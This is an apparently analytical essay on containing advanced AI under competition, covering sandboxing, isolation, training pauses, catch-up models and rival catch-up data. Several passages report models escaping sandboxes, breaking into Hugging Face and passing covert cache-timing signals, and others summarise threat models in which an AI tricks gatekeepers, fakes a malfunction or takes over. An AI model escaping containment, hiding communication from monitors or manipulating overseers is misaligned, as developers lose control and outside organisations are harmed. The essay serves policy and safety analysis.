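# Containing advanced AI under competition: catch-up by rivals and the incentive to grant riskier access

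## What does it mean to contain an AI system, and how does competition bear on it?

AI containment is the practice of limiting what an AI system can reach or act on. The system's developer, the company or laboratory that builds it, sets the limits. The strict form is isolation, in which the system runs on computers with no outside connection. A developer may instead allow the system a web browser, company files, a budget and a staff of engineers who follow its advice. For years, writers on AI risk discussed containment as a precaution against future machines smarter than people. It became an everyday engineering problem in 2026, when unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, broke into other organisations' systems during internal tests, as Hiscott and Hendrycks recounted in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

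Limiting an AI system's access reduces the harm it does when it misbehaves, but also makes it less useful. A developer that accepts this tradeoff may lose some or all of its lead over competitors, which is the time a rival needs, at its current pace, to reach the leader's present capability. A rival achieves catch-up when it closes that gap, by its own progress or by copying. People who want the most careful developer to stay in front regard catch-up as a loss. Others, who most fear a single AI that nobody can resist, would rather see several developers keep pace with one another.

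### A scale with more than one dimension

The basic tool of containment is the sandbox, a closed-off software environment. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes sandboxing for agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. Each component of an agent runs with a restricted view of the files, limited network access, and no passwords or keys unless someone grants them. A developer can tighten or loosen each of these limits, for example by giving the agent a stored copy of the web, a short list of permitted sites, or the live internet.

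How much a system may do without asking is separate from what it can reach. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose permission modes range from user approval of every action to fully autonomous work. Two agents with the same network connection can therefore be contained to very different degrees. It is also not always possible to say which of two systems has the stricter limits. One may have internet access but no money, while the other has a budget but no internet access. A comparison is safe only when one system's limits are at least as strict as the other's in every respect.

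Complete isolation, the strict end of the scale, is hard to achieve in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would train its most capable models without internet access, but said complete isolation was not feasible for now because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. OpenAI had earlier kept a few connections for metrics, logging and authentication. When it had its own AI agents attack them, the agents found weaknesses in almost every one of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

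Some scientists still want developers to start with strict containment. In an open letter with 499 signatures, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and others ask every organisation that builds or tests models capable of cyberattacks to disconnect them from the internet by default, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

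### What each kind of access adds

Resource access means everything a developer lets a system use. Computing power is the most basic resource, because a system cannot run without it. With more of it, a system can work longer or run as many copies at once. If the system does AI research, more computing power may create a research feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) lists abundant spare hardware among the conditions under which a self-improving AI could advance too fast for anyone to intervene.

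Code execution lets a system test its own programs, analyse data and run experiments, which is much of what makes it valuable to a research team. It also lets the system probe its surroundings. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions. They are only as secure as the software that separates the virtual computer from the real one. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents in OpenAI's trials escaped from such machines and found a covert way to signal each other. One agent changed what a processor held in its cache, a small fast memory, and another read the message from the resulting differences in loading time.

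A model with access to the developer's internal networks can reach source code, datasets and other machines, much as an employee can. A single breach can then spread, and a model with wide enough permissions might alter the safeguards meant to restrain it. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) treats infiltration by an AI insider as a distinct danger that is still hypothetical but may be near.

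Internet access gives an AI system current information, software packages and outside services, but it also exposes people outside the company to risks they never agreed to bear. Sourbut distinguishes breaking out of an environment from breaking into someone else's. Both have already happened, though by his account a full escape has not.

Money can buy most of the other resources. A system with a bank account and an internet connection could rent computers or hire people, so a cap on its computing power would constrain it less. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, the AI-risk researcher Sotala considers an AI whose makers put it in charge of a large corporation and let it use the corporation's resources freely. Such an AI would not need to steal anything or hide.

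Laboratory equipment would allow a system to run physical experiments and learn things that nobody has published. It would also add physical risks. Sotala lists biological warfare among the abilities that could make an AI catastrophic even if it were unremarkable at everything else. But control over equipment could also help people restrain an AI. Barrett and Baum suggest that people with technologically enhanced abilities might hold back an AI that improves its own hardware, because they could control the machinery needed to produce that hardware.

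Contact with people is the one resource a developer cannot remove entirely, because a system nobody hears from is useless. Even an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, has this contact. Barrett and Baum, drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, mention an AI that persuades or tricks its gatekeepers, and one that fakes a malfunction so that somebody switches the containment off. Sotala describes a slower route, in which an AI only advises a company but has never been wrong, so no employee will risk their job by overruling it.

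*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends giving an agent only the credentials, data and computing power that its task requires. This rule is sensible, but it restrains developers less than it appears to, because larger tasks require more access and a developer in a hurry has reason to assign them.

### Isolation, restricted release and pausing

Public debate often confuses three different measures. Isolation cuts a system's outside connections, restricted release offers a model only to selected users, and a pause stops the training of new or existing models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) found employees at both companies debating whether to keep future models for internal use and, separately, whether to train new ones at all.

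A model that the public cannot use may still have wide access inside the company. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites Anthropic's own account that only some of its internal agents run in sandboxes. According to the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, developers have often deployed no safeguards internally, Gioino reported in *We can't trust them completely* (2026). In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI was running them without their usual guardrails because it relied on the sandbox to contain them.

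A developer can also resume training after a pause while keeping the system isolated. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for the latest models the company meant to deploy, while engineers strengthened the training environments. After a further incident in September, the company paused again. It restarted training on 1 October, this time without live internet access, a policy it set out in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

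The three measures have different consequences for rivals. Restricted release prevents them from using distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, while the leader's own researchers keep using the withheld model, so the lead might even grow. Isolation limits that internal use and can slow the leader's research. A pause stops the training of the next model but not the use of existing ones, so its effect depends on how long it lasts and how much of the leader's progress comes from models it already has.

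### Containment in Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Barrett and Baum consider an AI that improves its own hardware or software until it far exceeds people in every respect. They want to prevent a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to let its holder dominate all others. They define containment as any measure that keeps an AI from gaining such an advantage. This includes the limits a developer sets, which they call confinement; "enforcement", in which other AI systems hold one AI back; and measures by the rest of society. Under this definition, a rival that catches up could become part of the containment, provided its own AI were able and motivated to restrain the leader's.

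They place containment in a fault tree, a diagram that safety engineers use to work backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. The catastrophe at the top occurs only if a superintelligent AI gains a decisive strategic advantage and acts unsafely. For the AI to gain the advantage, self-improvement up to superintelligence must be possible, someone must build an AI capable of starting it, and containment must fail. For it to act unsafely, people must fail to give it safe goals, it must not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it. Because all six conditions must hold, working containment would prevent the catastrophe on its own, even if every attempt to give the AI safe goals had failed.

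The logic becomes ambiguous one level further down. A developer can try to limit the takeoff, meaning the run of self-improvement, or try to confine the superintelligence that results. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if either barrier fails, but then explain that the AI gains its advantage if it takes off *and* nothing contains the result. They attach no probabilities to any branch. Suppose, for illustration, that the limits on takeoff fail with a probability of 30% and confinement fails with a probability of 50%, independently of each other. Containment then fails in 15% of cases if both must fail (0.3 × 0.5), and in 65% if one failure is enough (0.3 + 0.5 − 0.15). The lower figure fits their definition better, since an AI that takes off but stays confined has gained no decisive advantage.

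The second barrier can fail because the AI escapes or because its developers never contained it. Barrett and Baum suggest that developers might not contain an AI because they are unable to, because they expect containment not to work, or because they want their AI to win the advantage. The last reason suggests a link to competition.

### Letting an AI out on purpose

In the 2016 blog series *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala responds to the argument that AI poses no threat because its makers will keep it confined. He argues that an AI might escape or end up in control while formally confined, and that its makers might also release it deliberately. He lists competition first among the motives for deliberate release. A business that hands more decisions to AI may outcompete one that does not, so each wants its systems to act more independently than its competitors' do. Other makers might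 believe that confining an AI is wrong, feel sure that theirs is safe, or be desperate, like the losing side in a war. His later list adds criminals and terrorists.

Sotala expects the danger of a malfunction to restrain large, established companies and give startups an opportunity. As evidence that firms accept such dangers, he cites automated trading, where companies entrust enormous sums to software. In 2012, a glitch cost the trading firm Knight Capital 440 million dollars. The example supports the claim that firms grant risky autonomy for profit, but it is weaker evidence about races because Sotala does not show that a close rival pushed Knight Capital into the risk. The firm also bore the loss itself, whereas an AI that breaks out can harm people who never agreed to the risk, so its developer has less reason to be careful.

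### Two claims and a possible loop

The first of two claims about containment under competition is that isolation lets rivals catch up. An isolated system contributes less to research and earns less money, so the leader slows down while its rivals continue at their own pace. OpenAI's experience gives some support to the idea that isolation slows research, since the company reported that stricter security for its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". How much a developer loses through isolation is less certain. According to Engadget, OpenAI also says that its models do not need the live internet for training or for most evaluation, because they can work with a stored copy of the web. If that is right, a developer could give up live internet access and lose little of its lead.

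The other claim, which runs in the opposite direction, is that a developer will grant riskier access when its rivals are closer. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify this for a company acting alone. Researchers told Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, that the leading companies were too focused on racing towards more capable and autonomous systems while safety fell behind. Their testimony is informed, but it cannot separate the effect of a close race from that of ambition or the prospect of profit, which would tempt even a developer with no rivals. Formal models of the choice are meant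 to isolate the effect of rivalry.

If both claims hold, they can form a loop. The leader isolates its system and slows down, a rival draws closer, and the leader restores some of the access it had withdrawn. If the rival keeps its own limits, the leader speeds up and its lead grows again, which eases the pressure, though the restored access adds some risk. If the rival loosens its limits too, the lead stays short and both developers run greater risks without either gaining on the other.

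Containment might even prompt this response before anyone has caught up. A developer that announces a powerful but confined system also reveals that the system could do more without its limits. A rival may decide, because of different assumptions or wishful thinking, that the first team was stricter than it needed to be, and build a similar system with fewer limits to get ahead. A third team can reason the same way about the second, until somebody drops a limit that was holding back a dangerous system. This argument assumes that developers disagree about how much containment is enough and are free to act on their own view. Agreement alone might not prevent this, though, because a developer that is desperate in Sotala's sense releases its AI despite knowing the danger.

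## When would isolating the leading AI let rivals catch up?

Isolating the leading AI lets rivals catch up only if it makes the leader progress more slowly than they do. Isolation may slow the leader only a little, because much of the work that produces a better AI system already happens inside a data centre. It also stops rivals from copying the system, which can slow them down.

### What isolation takes away and what it leaves

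An isolated system has no customers, so its developer earns nothing from its best model and learns nothing from how customers use it, though the developer can still sell older models. The system cannot order supplies, run a physical experiment, sign a contract or attack other people's computers. Its results affect the outside world only when a person acts on them.

Isolation would slow research much less if the work consists of reasoning and computation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers how AI might compress a century of technological progress into a decade. It predicts the greatest acceleration in fields such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and less in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development. Isolation would widen that difference. A sealed AI could finish a proof without help,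 but people would have to make and test any drug it designed. AI research is closer to mathematics, because most of its experiments are computer programs. A sealed system could therefore do a great deal to help develop its successor while barely affecting medicine or manufacturing.

Those programs need computing power, though, which developers have to pay for. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year. Better training algorithms have multiplied this by the equivalent of another threefold a year, and improvements made after training by roughly threefold again, by Anthropic's informal estimate. The combined growth is about 40-fold a year. As an illustration, if isolation reduced a developer's revenue so much that its computing power stopped growing while its software kept improving at the old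 rate, the combined growth would fall to ninefold a year. If each tenfold increase brings the same gain in capability, the developer would advance at about 59% of its former pace.

The real loss could be smaller, because investors may pay for new chips before a model earns anything. It could also be larger, because researchers need computing power to discover better algorithms. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that computing power could become a tighter constraint on research as other bottlenecks ease.

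An isolated system can also give advice, but people can carry it out only as fast as they and their institutions work. An AI might design a better chip in an afternoon, but engineers would still have to check the design and a factory would have to build it.

### What it costs to pass work through people

Nobody has measured how much an isolated AI would lose by working through people. The nearest evidence comes from programming, where AI systems now write code much faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. By April 2026 each active developer was submitting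 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each reviewer.

The company coped mostly by relaxing human review. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Even so, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than other changes to go from first human review to acceptance.

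If the company had kept its old standard of review, with each reviewer handling no more changes than before, it could have accepted about 1.5 times its earlier volume instead of 3.1 times. The calculation is rough, since reviewers may have had time to spare, but it suggests that strict human review would have cut the company's output by about half. He and colleagues also found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed. This gives some support to the view that much human review is unnecessary, although a count of reversals misses defects nobody has noticed.

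*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites the company StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review of code. People also seem to be reviewing code less closely in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research projects and found that reviewers now write fewer comments per thousand lines of code, whether or not an AI wrote the code. A developer that isolates its AI would also be tempted to have people check results less so that they leave the data centre faster, but the isolation would then protect less.

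Gains shrink further on the way to a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Those who adopted every generation of AI tools, up to agents that work alone until a task is finished, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes). But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (the packaged versions that users receive). The researchers attribute this to the human stages of production, which AI speeds up far less. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This elasticity measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other, and zero means that it cannot do so at all.

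A small calculation, with equal weights assumed for simplicity, gives a sense of what 0.25 means. Let a stage of production combine AI output x and human effort h according to

y = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If AI output x and human effort h both start at 1, then y is also 1. Tripling x raises y to 1.24, but because human effort limits y, even unlimited AI output raises it only to 1.26.

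In September 2026 OpenAI, a leading developer, claimed to have an automated "research intern" that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. It also disclosed, according to KultureGeek's *OpenAI affirme disposer d'un stagiaire de recherche automatisé*, that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents had completed successfully in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), uses a different measure, the share of all four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents complete without help. This share rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Agents succeeded alone 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

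Isolation doesn't have to interrupt this kind of help, as long as the researchers can work inside the sealed environment. Rivals' agents need help too, so the disadvantage specific to isolation comes from the added checks, such as having a person inspect every dataset and software package that enters and every result that leaves. A developer might hardly notice a few such checks but would lose a great deal if it sealed the system off from its own researchers. When OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

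### A simple model of catch-up

The following model is an illustration, with assumed numbers. Suppose isolation affects a share f of the leader's work and makes that share take k times as long, while the rest goes on as before. Work that used to take one month now takes (1 − f) + fk months. The leader's speed, as a fraction of its speed before isolation, is therefore

c = 1 / ((1 − f) + fk).

Let r be the rival's speed on the same scale, so that r = 1 means the rival moves as fast as the leader did before isolation. Let L be the lead in months at that pace. The rival gains r − c on the leader every month and catches up after

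T = L / (r − c) months.

Suppose the leader is four months ahead and the rival has r = 1. If isolation stopped the leader completely, the rival would catch up in four months. If isolation instead makes a tenth of the work five times slower (f = 0.1, k = 5), the leader's speed c falls to 0.71 and the rival needs 14 months, because the leader keeps moving. The rival reaches the leader's present capability after four months, but by then the leader has gained the equivalent of another 2.9 months. While the rival covers that distance, the leader gains 2.0 more, and so on. If c is at least as large as r, the rival never catches up.

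Months until a rival with r = 1 closes a four-month lead:

| Share of work affected (f) | Twice as slow (k = 2) | Five times as slow (k = 5) | Ten times as slow (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 14 | 8.4 |
| 30% | 17 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 12 | 6.0 | 4.9 |

For r = 1 the formula simplifies to T = L × (1 + 1/(f(k − 1))), where f(k − 1) is the extra time that isolation adds to a month's work. Small delays barely threaten the lead. If isolation added 2%, the rival would take 17 years to catch up, and neither developer's speed is likely to stay constant for that long. If OpenAI is right that its models can do almost everything with a stored copy of the web, then removing live internet access would delay a developer only slightly.

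The same formula applies to other ways containment could slow the leader. OpenAI's monitoring can use about 20% of the computing power spent on running the models it checks, according to the Ukrainian report *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. If that made all of the leader's work take 20% longer, and rivals did no monitoring, they would need 24 months to close a four-month lead. With the earlier hypothetical loss of revenue, which cut the leader to 59% of its pace, they would need about ten months.

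Isolation may also be temporary, so that the leader loses only part of its lead. Six months of isolation at a speed of 0.71 would shrink the lead by 1.7 months, to 2.3 months. A careful developer could therefore isolate a system during its most dangerous phase and still stay ahead. Isolation would have to last much longer to produce several equal AIs, as some might hope.

In the model, the leading system and its developer are a single unit, but a developer can move its resources to other work. KultureGeek reports that OpenAI cut the processors assigned to its Astra models by 59.2% in one week when their hacking abilities caused new concern, and gave much of that computing power to other models. Work on Astra slowed, but OpenAI's research as a whole slowed less.

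### A research feedback loop inside the data centre

Constant speeds become a poor assumption once AI systems do much of the research that improves them. Isolation does not prevent this, because copies of a system can design, run and analyse software experiments without any outside connection. To add a research feedback loop to the example, let the leader's AI make the unaffected share of the work s times faster, so that

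c = 1 / ((1 − f)/s + fk).

With f = 0.1 and k = 5 as before, a speed-up of s = 1.8 restores the leader to its old pace. At s = 2 the leader moves at 1.05 times that pace, and a rival without a loop of its own falls further behind every month.

A rival a few months behind would probably have a loop too, with weaker AI but no isolation. Suppose its AI makes the same nine-tenths of its work 1.5 times faster. The rival then moves at a speed of 1.43, compared with the leader's 1.05, and catches up in less than 11 months, sooner than if neither had used AI in research. The leader is held back by the tenth of its work that isolation delays, which takes up a growing share of its time as AI speeds up the rest. Even infinitely fast AI could only raise the isolated leader's speed to 2, whereas the rival could in principle reach 10.

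The result reverses if isolation affects very little of the work. With f = 0.01 and the same speed-ups, the leader moves at 1.83 and the rival at 1.49, so the lead grows. A feedback loop therefore increases the progress lost to each remaining human gate. The loop keeps an isolated leader ahead only when there are few gates or when its AI is much better than the rival's.

How strong the loop is today remains uncertain. According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents now put in 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day for each researcher, up from 0.5. Capability growth has not sped up nearly as much. OpenAI has gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of a capability index from the research organisation Epoch AI, whose estimate for the period since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The two figures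 rest on different data and periods, so the gap between them is weak evidence by itself, but both are hard to reconcile with a powerful loop so far. Staff also told OpenAI that people had supplied most of the core ideas behind its latest models.

That may change. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Such a system would depend less on people, so its developer would lose less by isolating it.

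### How rivals copy a leader they cannot reach

So far we have assumed that the rival's speed is its own achievement, but part of it may come from copying the leader. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports an argument that following is easier than leading, because extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns at the frontier and because a follower can distil the leader's model by training on outputs from the interface that paying customers use.

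Isolation closes that interface for the newest model. If copying had supplied a fifth of the rival's speed, ending it would reduce r from 1 to 0.8, and the time to catch up with an isolated leader moving at 0.71 would rise from 14 months to 47. If copying had supplied 30%, the rival would slow to 0.7 and never catch up, so isolation would preserve the lead. These shares are invented, and the change would not be sudden, because rivals could go on distilling the older models that the leader still sells. They could also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

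A rival could also close most of the gap quickly by stealing the model's weights, the numbers that a system learns in training, and getting the model running. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it is currently impossible to prevent states from doing this. They place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means resisting the best-equipped states. Reaching level four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes. Isolating a data centre makes theft over a network harder, but staff could still steal or leak the weights.

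Employees can also leave and take their knowledge of methods with them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that talent still moves between the leading laboratories, which they see as evidence that no all-out race has begun. It is less clear how much a rival gains from a leaked method, because the rival may need new equipment and a new design, and switching can take almost as long as starting again.

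Finally, rivals may discover the same advances independently. Developers draw on much of the same published science, so others can often make an advance that one of them can make. Isolation blocks distillation, but it doesn't prevent independent discovery or staff moves. It should therefore hinder rivals who depend on copying much more than rivals with strong research of their own.

A desperate state could instead stop the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that a country facing domination by another's AI would consider sabotage or even a missile strike on a data centre. Such an attack would reduce c to zero while the damage lasted.

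### Disconnecting the front-runner on purpose

Some people who want rivals to catch up would isolate the leading AI for that purpose. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) recommends restricting AI systems to slow their rise to power and give other AIs time to develop. Wu says developers should keep a system off the internet as far as possible, supply its training data offline and give it only the hardware its task requires. They should also limit its ability to maintain its own machines or obtain electricity. If an AI makes a scientific breakthrough, they should disconnect it from any contact they might not be able to control. If it tries to apply the breakthrough, for instance by buying raw materials for a drug it has invented, they should shut it down.

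Wu prefers several competing AIs because they could hold one another in check. If one AI wanted to exterminate humanity, others that stood to lose by it might resist, and an AI that took a harmless instruction to a disastrous extreme would have limited power. Conflict among the AIs might also leave room for people to survive. The argument requires the other AIs to be able and willing to resist, which Wu makes plausible but does not establish. Wu accepts that having many AIs could still end badly for people, and says an arms race makes domination by a single AI more likely.

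The limit on hardware is probably the more effective part of the plan, because a disconnected AI can still do software research if it has plenty of computing power. An AI that is short of computing power can do little of this research, even if it is connected.

But most of the restrictions in Wu's plan apply to every AI project, and if every developer slows down equally, c equals r and nobody catches up. Rivals can catch up only if the rules restrict the leader more than them. The rule about breakthroughs comes closer to this, since it applies to whichever AI has just made one. But the leader's own developers would have to enforce it, knowing they were giving up their advantage. Wu concedes that large technology companies had already built AI products without following the advice on connections and hardware.

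The dissertation also distinguishes capability from power. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945, and even then the United States did not control the world. Rivals can use such a delay to build a defence, which usually takes less time than building the means to dominate. Isolation lengthens the delay because an isolated AI can turn its discoveries into weapons or factories only through people. Isolation could therefore limit an AI's impact even as its lead in capability grew.

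That protection might be fragile. Rivals cannot easily prepare for capabilities they know nothing about, and a developer that lifted the isolation after a year would release its accumulated lead all at once. Wu suggests that researchers nearing a decisive breakthrough should publish its general direction and possible consequences, but not the technical details, so that others can prepare.

### Can a short lead be decisive?

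Rivals gain little from being able to catch up in 14 months if the leader can win in six. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Its supporters expect AI systems to take over AI research. They argue that the developer with the best AI would then improve fastest, so its lead could only grow. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent supporter, thinks a lead of a few months could plausibly be decisive, because AI might go from roughly human-level to far beyond it in that time. Anthropic once told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

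If this is right, isolation helps rivals only when it holds the leader back before the loop becomes powerful. After that, the leader could advance faster than its rivals even from inside a sealed data centre. But the last step of the doctrine is to build the weapons and automated industries that are supposed to bring dominance, which an isolated AI cannot do. A developer or government that wanted to dominate would have to end the isolation or put a great many people to work on the AI's instructions, and either might alert its rivals.

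Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a short lead is enough for a decisive strategic advantage. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. Supporters of a race seem to assume that some level gives its owner such an advantage over anyone even one level below. The advantage may instead require a gap as wide as that between levels 15 and 30, in which case a rival that stays close behind remains safe. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, accept that a small lead might compound into a much larger one. But they find it "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, because its holder would also have to limit the harm from retaliation, perhaps nuclear, to what it could bear. The historical examples support these doubts, though none involves a technology that improves itself.

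The two sides therefore disagree about how fast a feedback loop would widen the lead, and about how wide a lead has to be to allow domination. We can learn something about the first question from measured gaps between developers, but little about the second, because nobody has yet tried to turn a lead in AI into domination.

Even a very fast feedback loop might not give any human a decisive strategic advantage, because a developer or state holds that advantage only while it controls its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a feedback loop makes losing control more likely, because development becomes faster and less cautious. Supporters of the dominance doctrine assume that the operators will stay in control. Amadori and colleagues identify this assumption as the main point of disagreement between those supporters and people who expect superintelligent AI to lead to extinction.

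Isolation answers only part of this objection. A leader that keeps its system sealed is more cautious, but if the AI quickly builds one successor after another inside the data centre, staff still have little time to understand each system before the next replaces it. They may also come to rely on the AI's account of what it has built. If the staff lost control, rivals that later caught up, perhaps by coming to rely on similar systems themselves, would face the AI instead of its developer.

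## How fast have rivals caught up with models that were withheld or paused?

Since August 2025, rivals have taken between three weeks and three and a half months to match the newest leading public model. The evidence is less clear on whether rivals gain when a developer withholds a model or pauses its training. The developers that did so in 2026 stopped only part of their work. OpenAI's pauses are the best documented, and by November it had not clearly lost its position relative to rivals.

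### How long a leading model stays in front

Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each model that beat every earlier one on its release, Epoch counted the days until another model passed it. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

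Developers often overtake their own models, so the seven-week figure doesn't measure how long rivals took to catch up. On Epoch's scores, six models took first place in turn between the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and the end of April 2026. OpenAI made five of them, and the other, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, led for 23 days.

A better measure of the lead is how long it took another company to release a model that scored at least as high. The table below shows these times, calculated from Epoch's scores and release dates.

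| Leading model | Released | Score | First model from another company to match it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 7 October 2025 | 150.5 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
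| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 |

The median catch-up time is 63 days, or about two months. That is half the four-month lead assumed in the earlier formula, so every catch-up time in that example would halve. If the leader slowed to 0.71 of its pace, a rival would catch up in seven months instead of 14.

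These figures are less exact than they look. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference is well within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, came out on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex and scored only 0.3 points less. Epoch also recalculates old scores as new tests and models arrive, which can change the order. In its scores from May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5.3 Codex, which would mean a rival matched Codex in 14 days instead of 70.

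The same thing happened at the top of the index. In June, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. Epoch's later table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. Either way, Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI in 47 days.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Open-weight models lag further behind. Nobody can restrict or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so this lag is a rough measure of how long a new capability stays with companies that can still limit who uses it.

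Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, slightly longer than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It repeatedly resampled the test results and recalculated the scores, and treated the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples.

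The 5% rule favors the open models. If Epoch instead required the open model to score higher, the lag would grow to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, which the leading models cover in about seven months at Epoch's estimated pace of 14 points a year, closer to the stricter estimate.

Epoch also gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones. The leading closed labs also do not always release their best models.

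The lag between open and closed models is the age of the closed model that the follower has matched. The follower may need longer than that to reach the current leader, which may be an unusually large advance over the matched model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), using a different index from the company Artificial Analysis, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. GLM-5.2 scored 51, but by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60.

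### The lag in hacking ability

Skill at cyberattacks gave developers the most reason to withhold models in 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares this skill in two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of older closed models. It covers no other abilities, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about them.

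AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also tested models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

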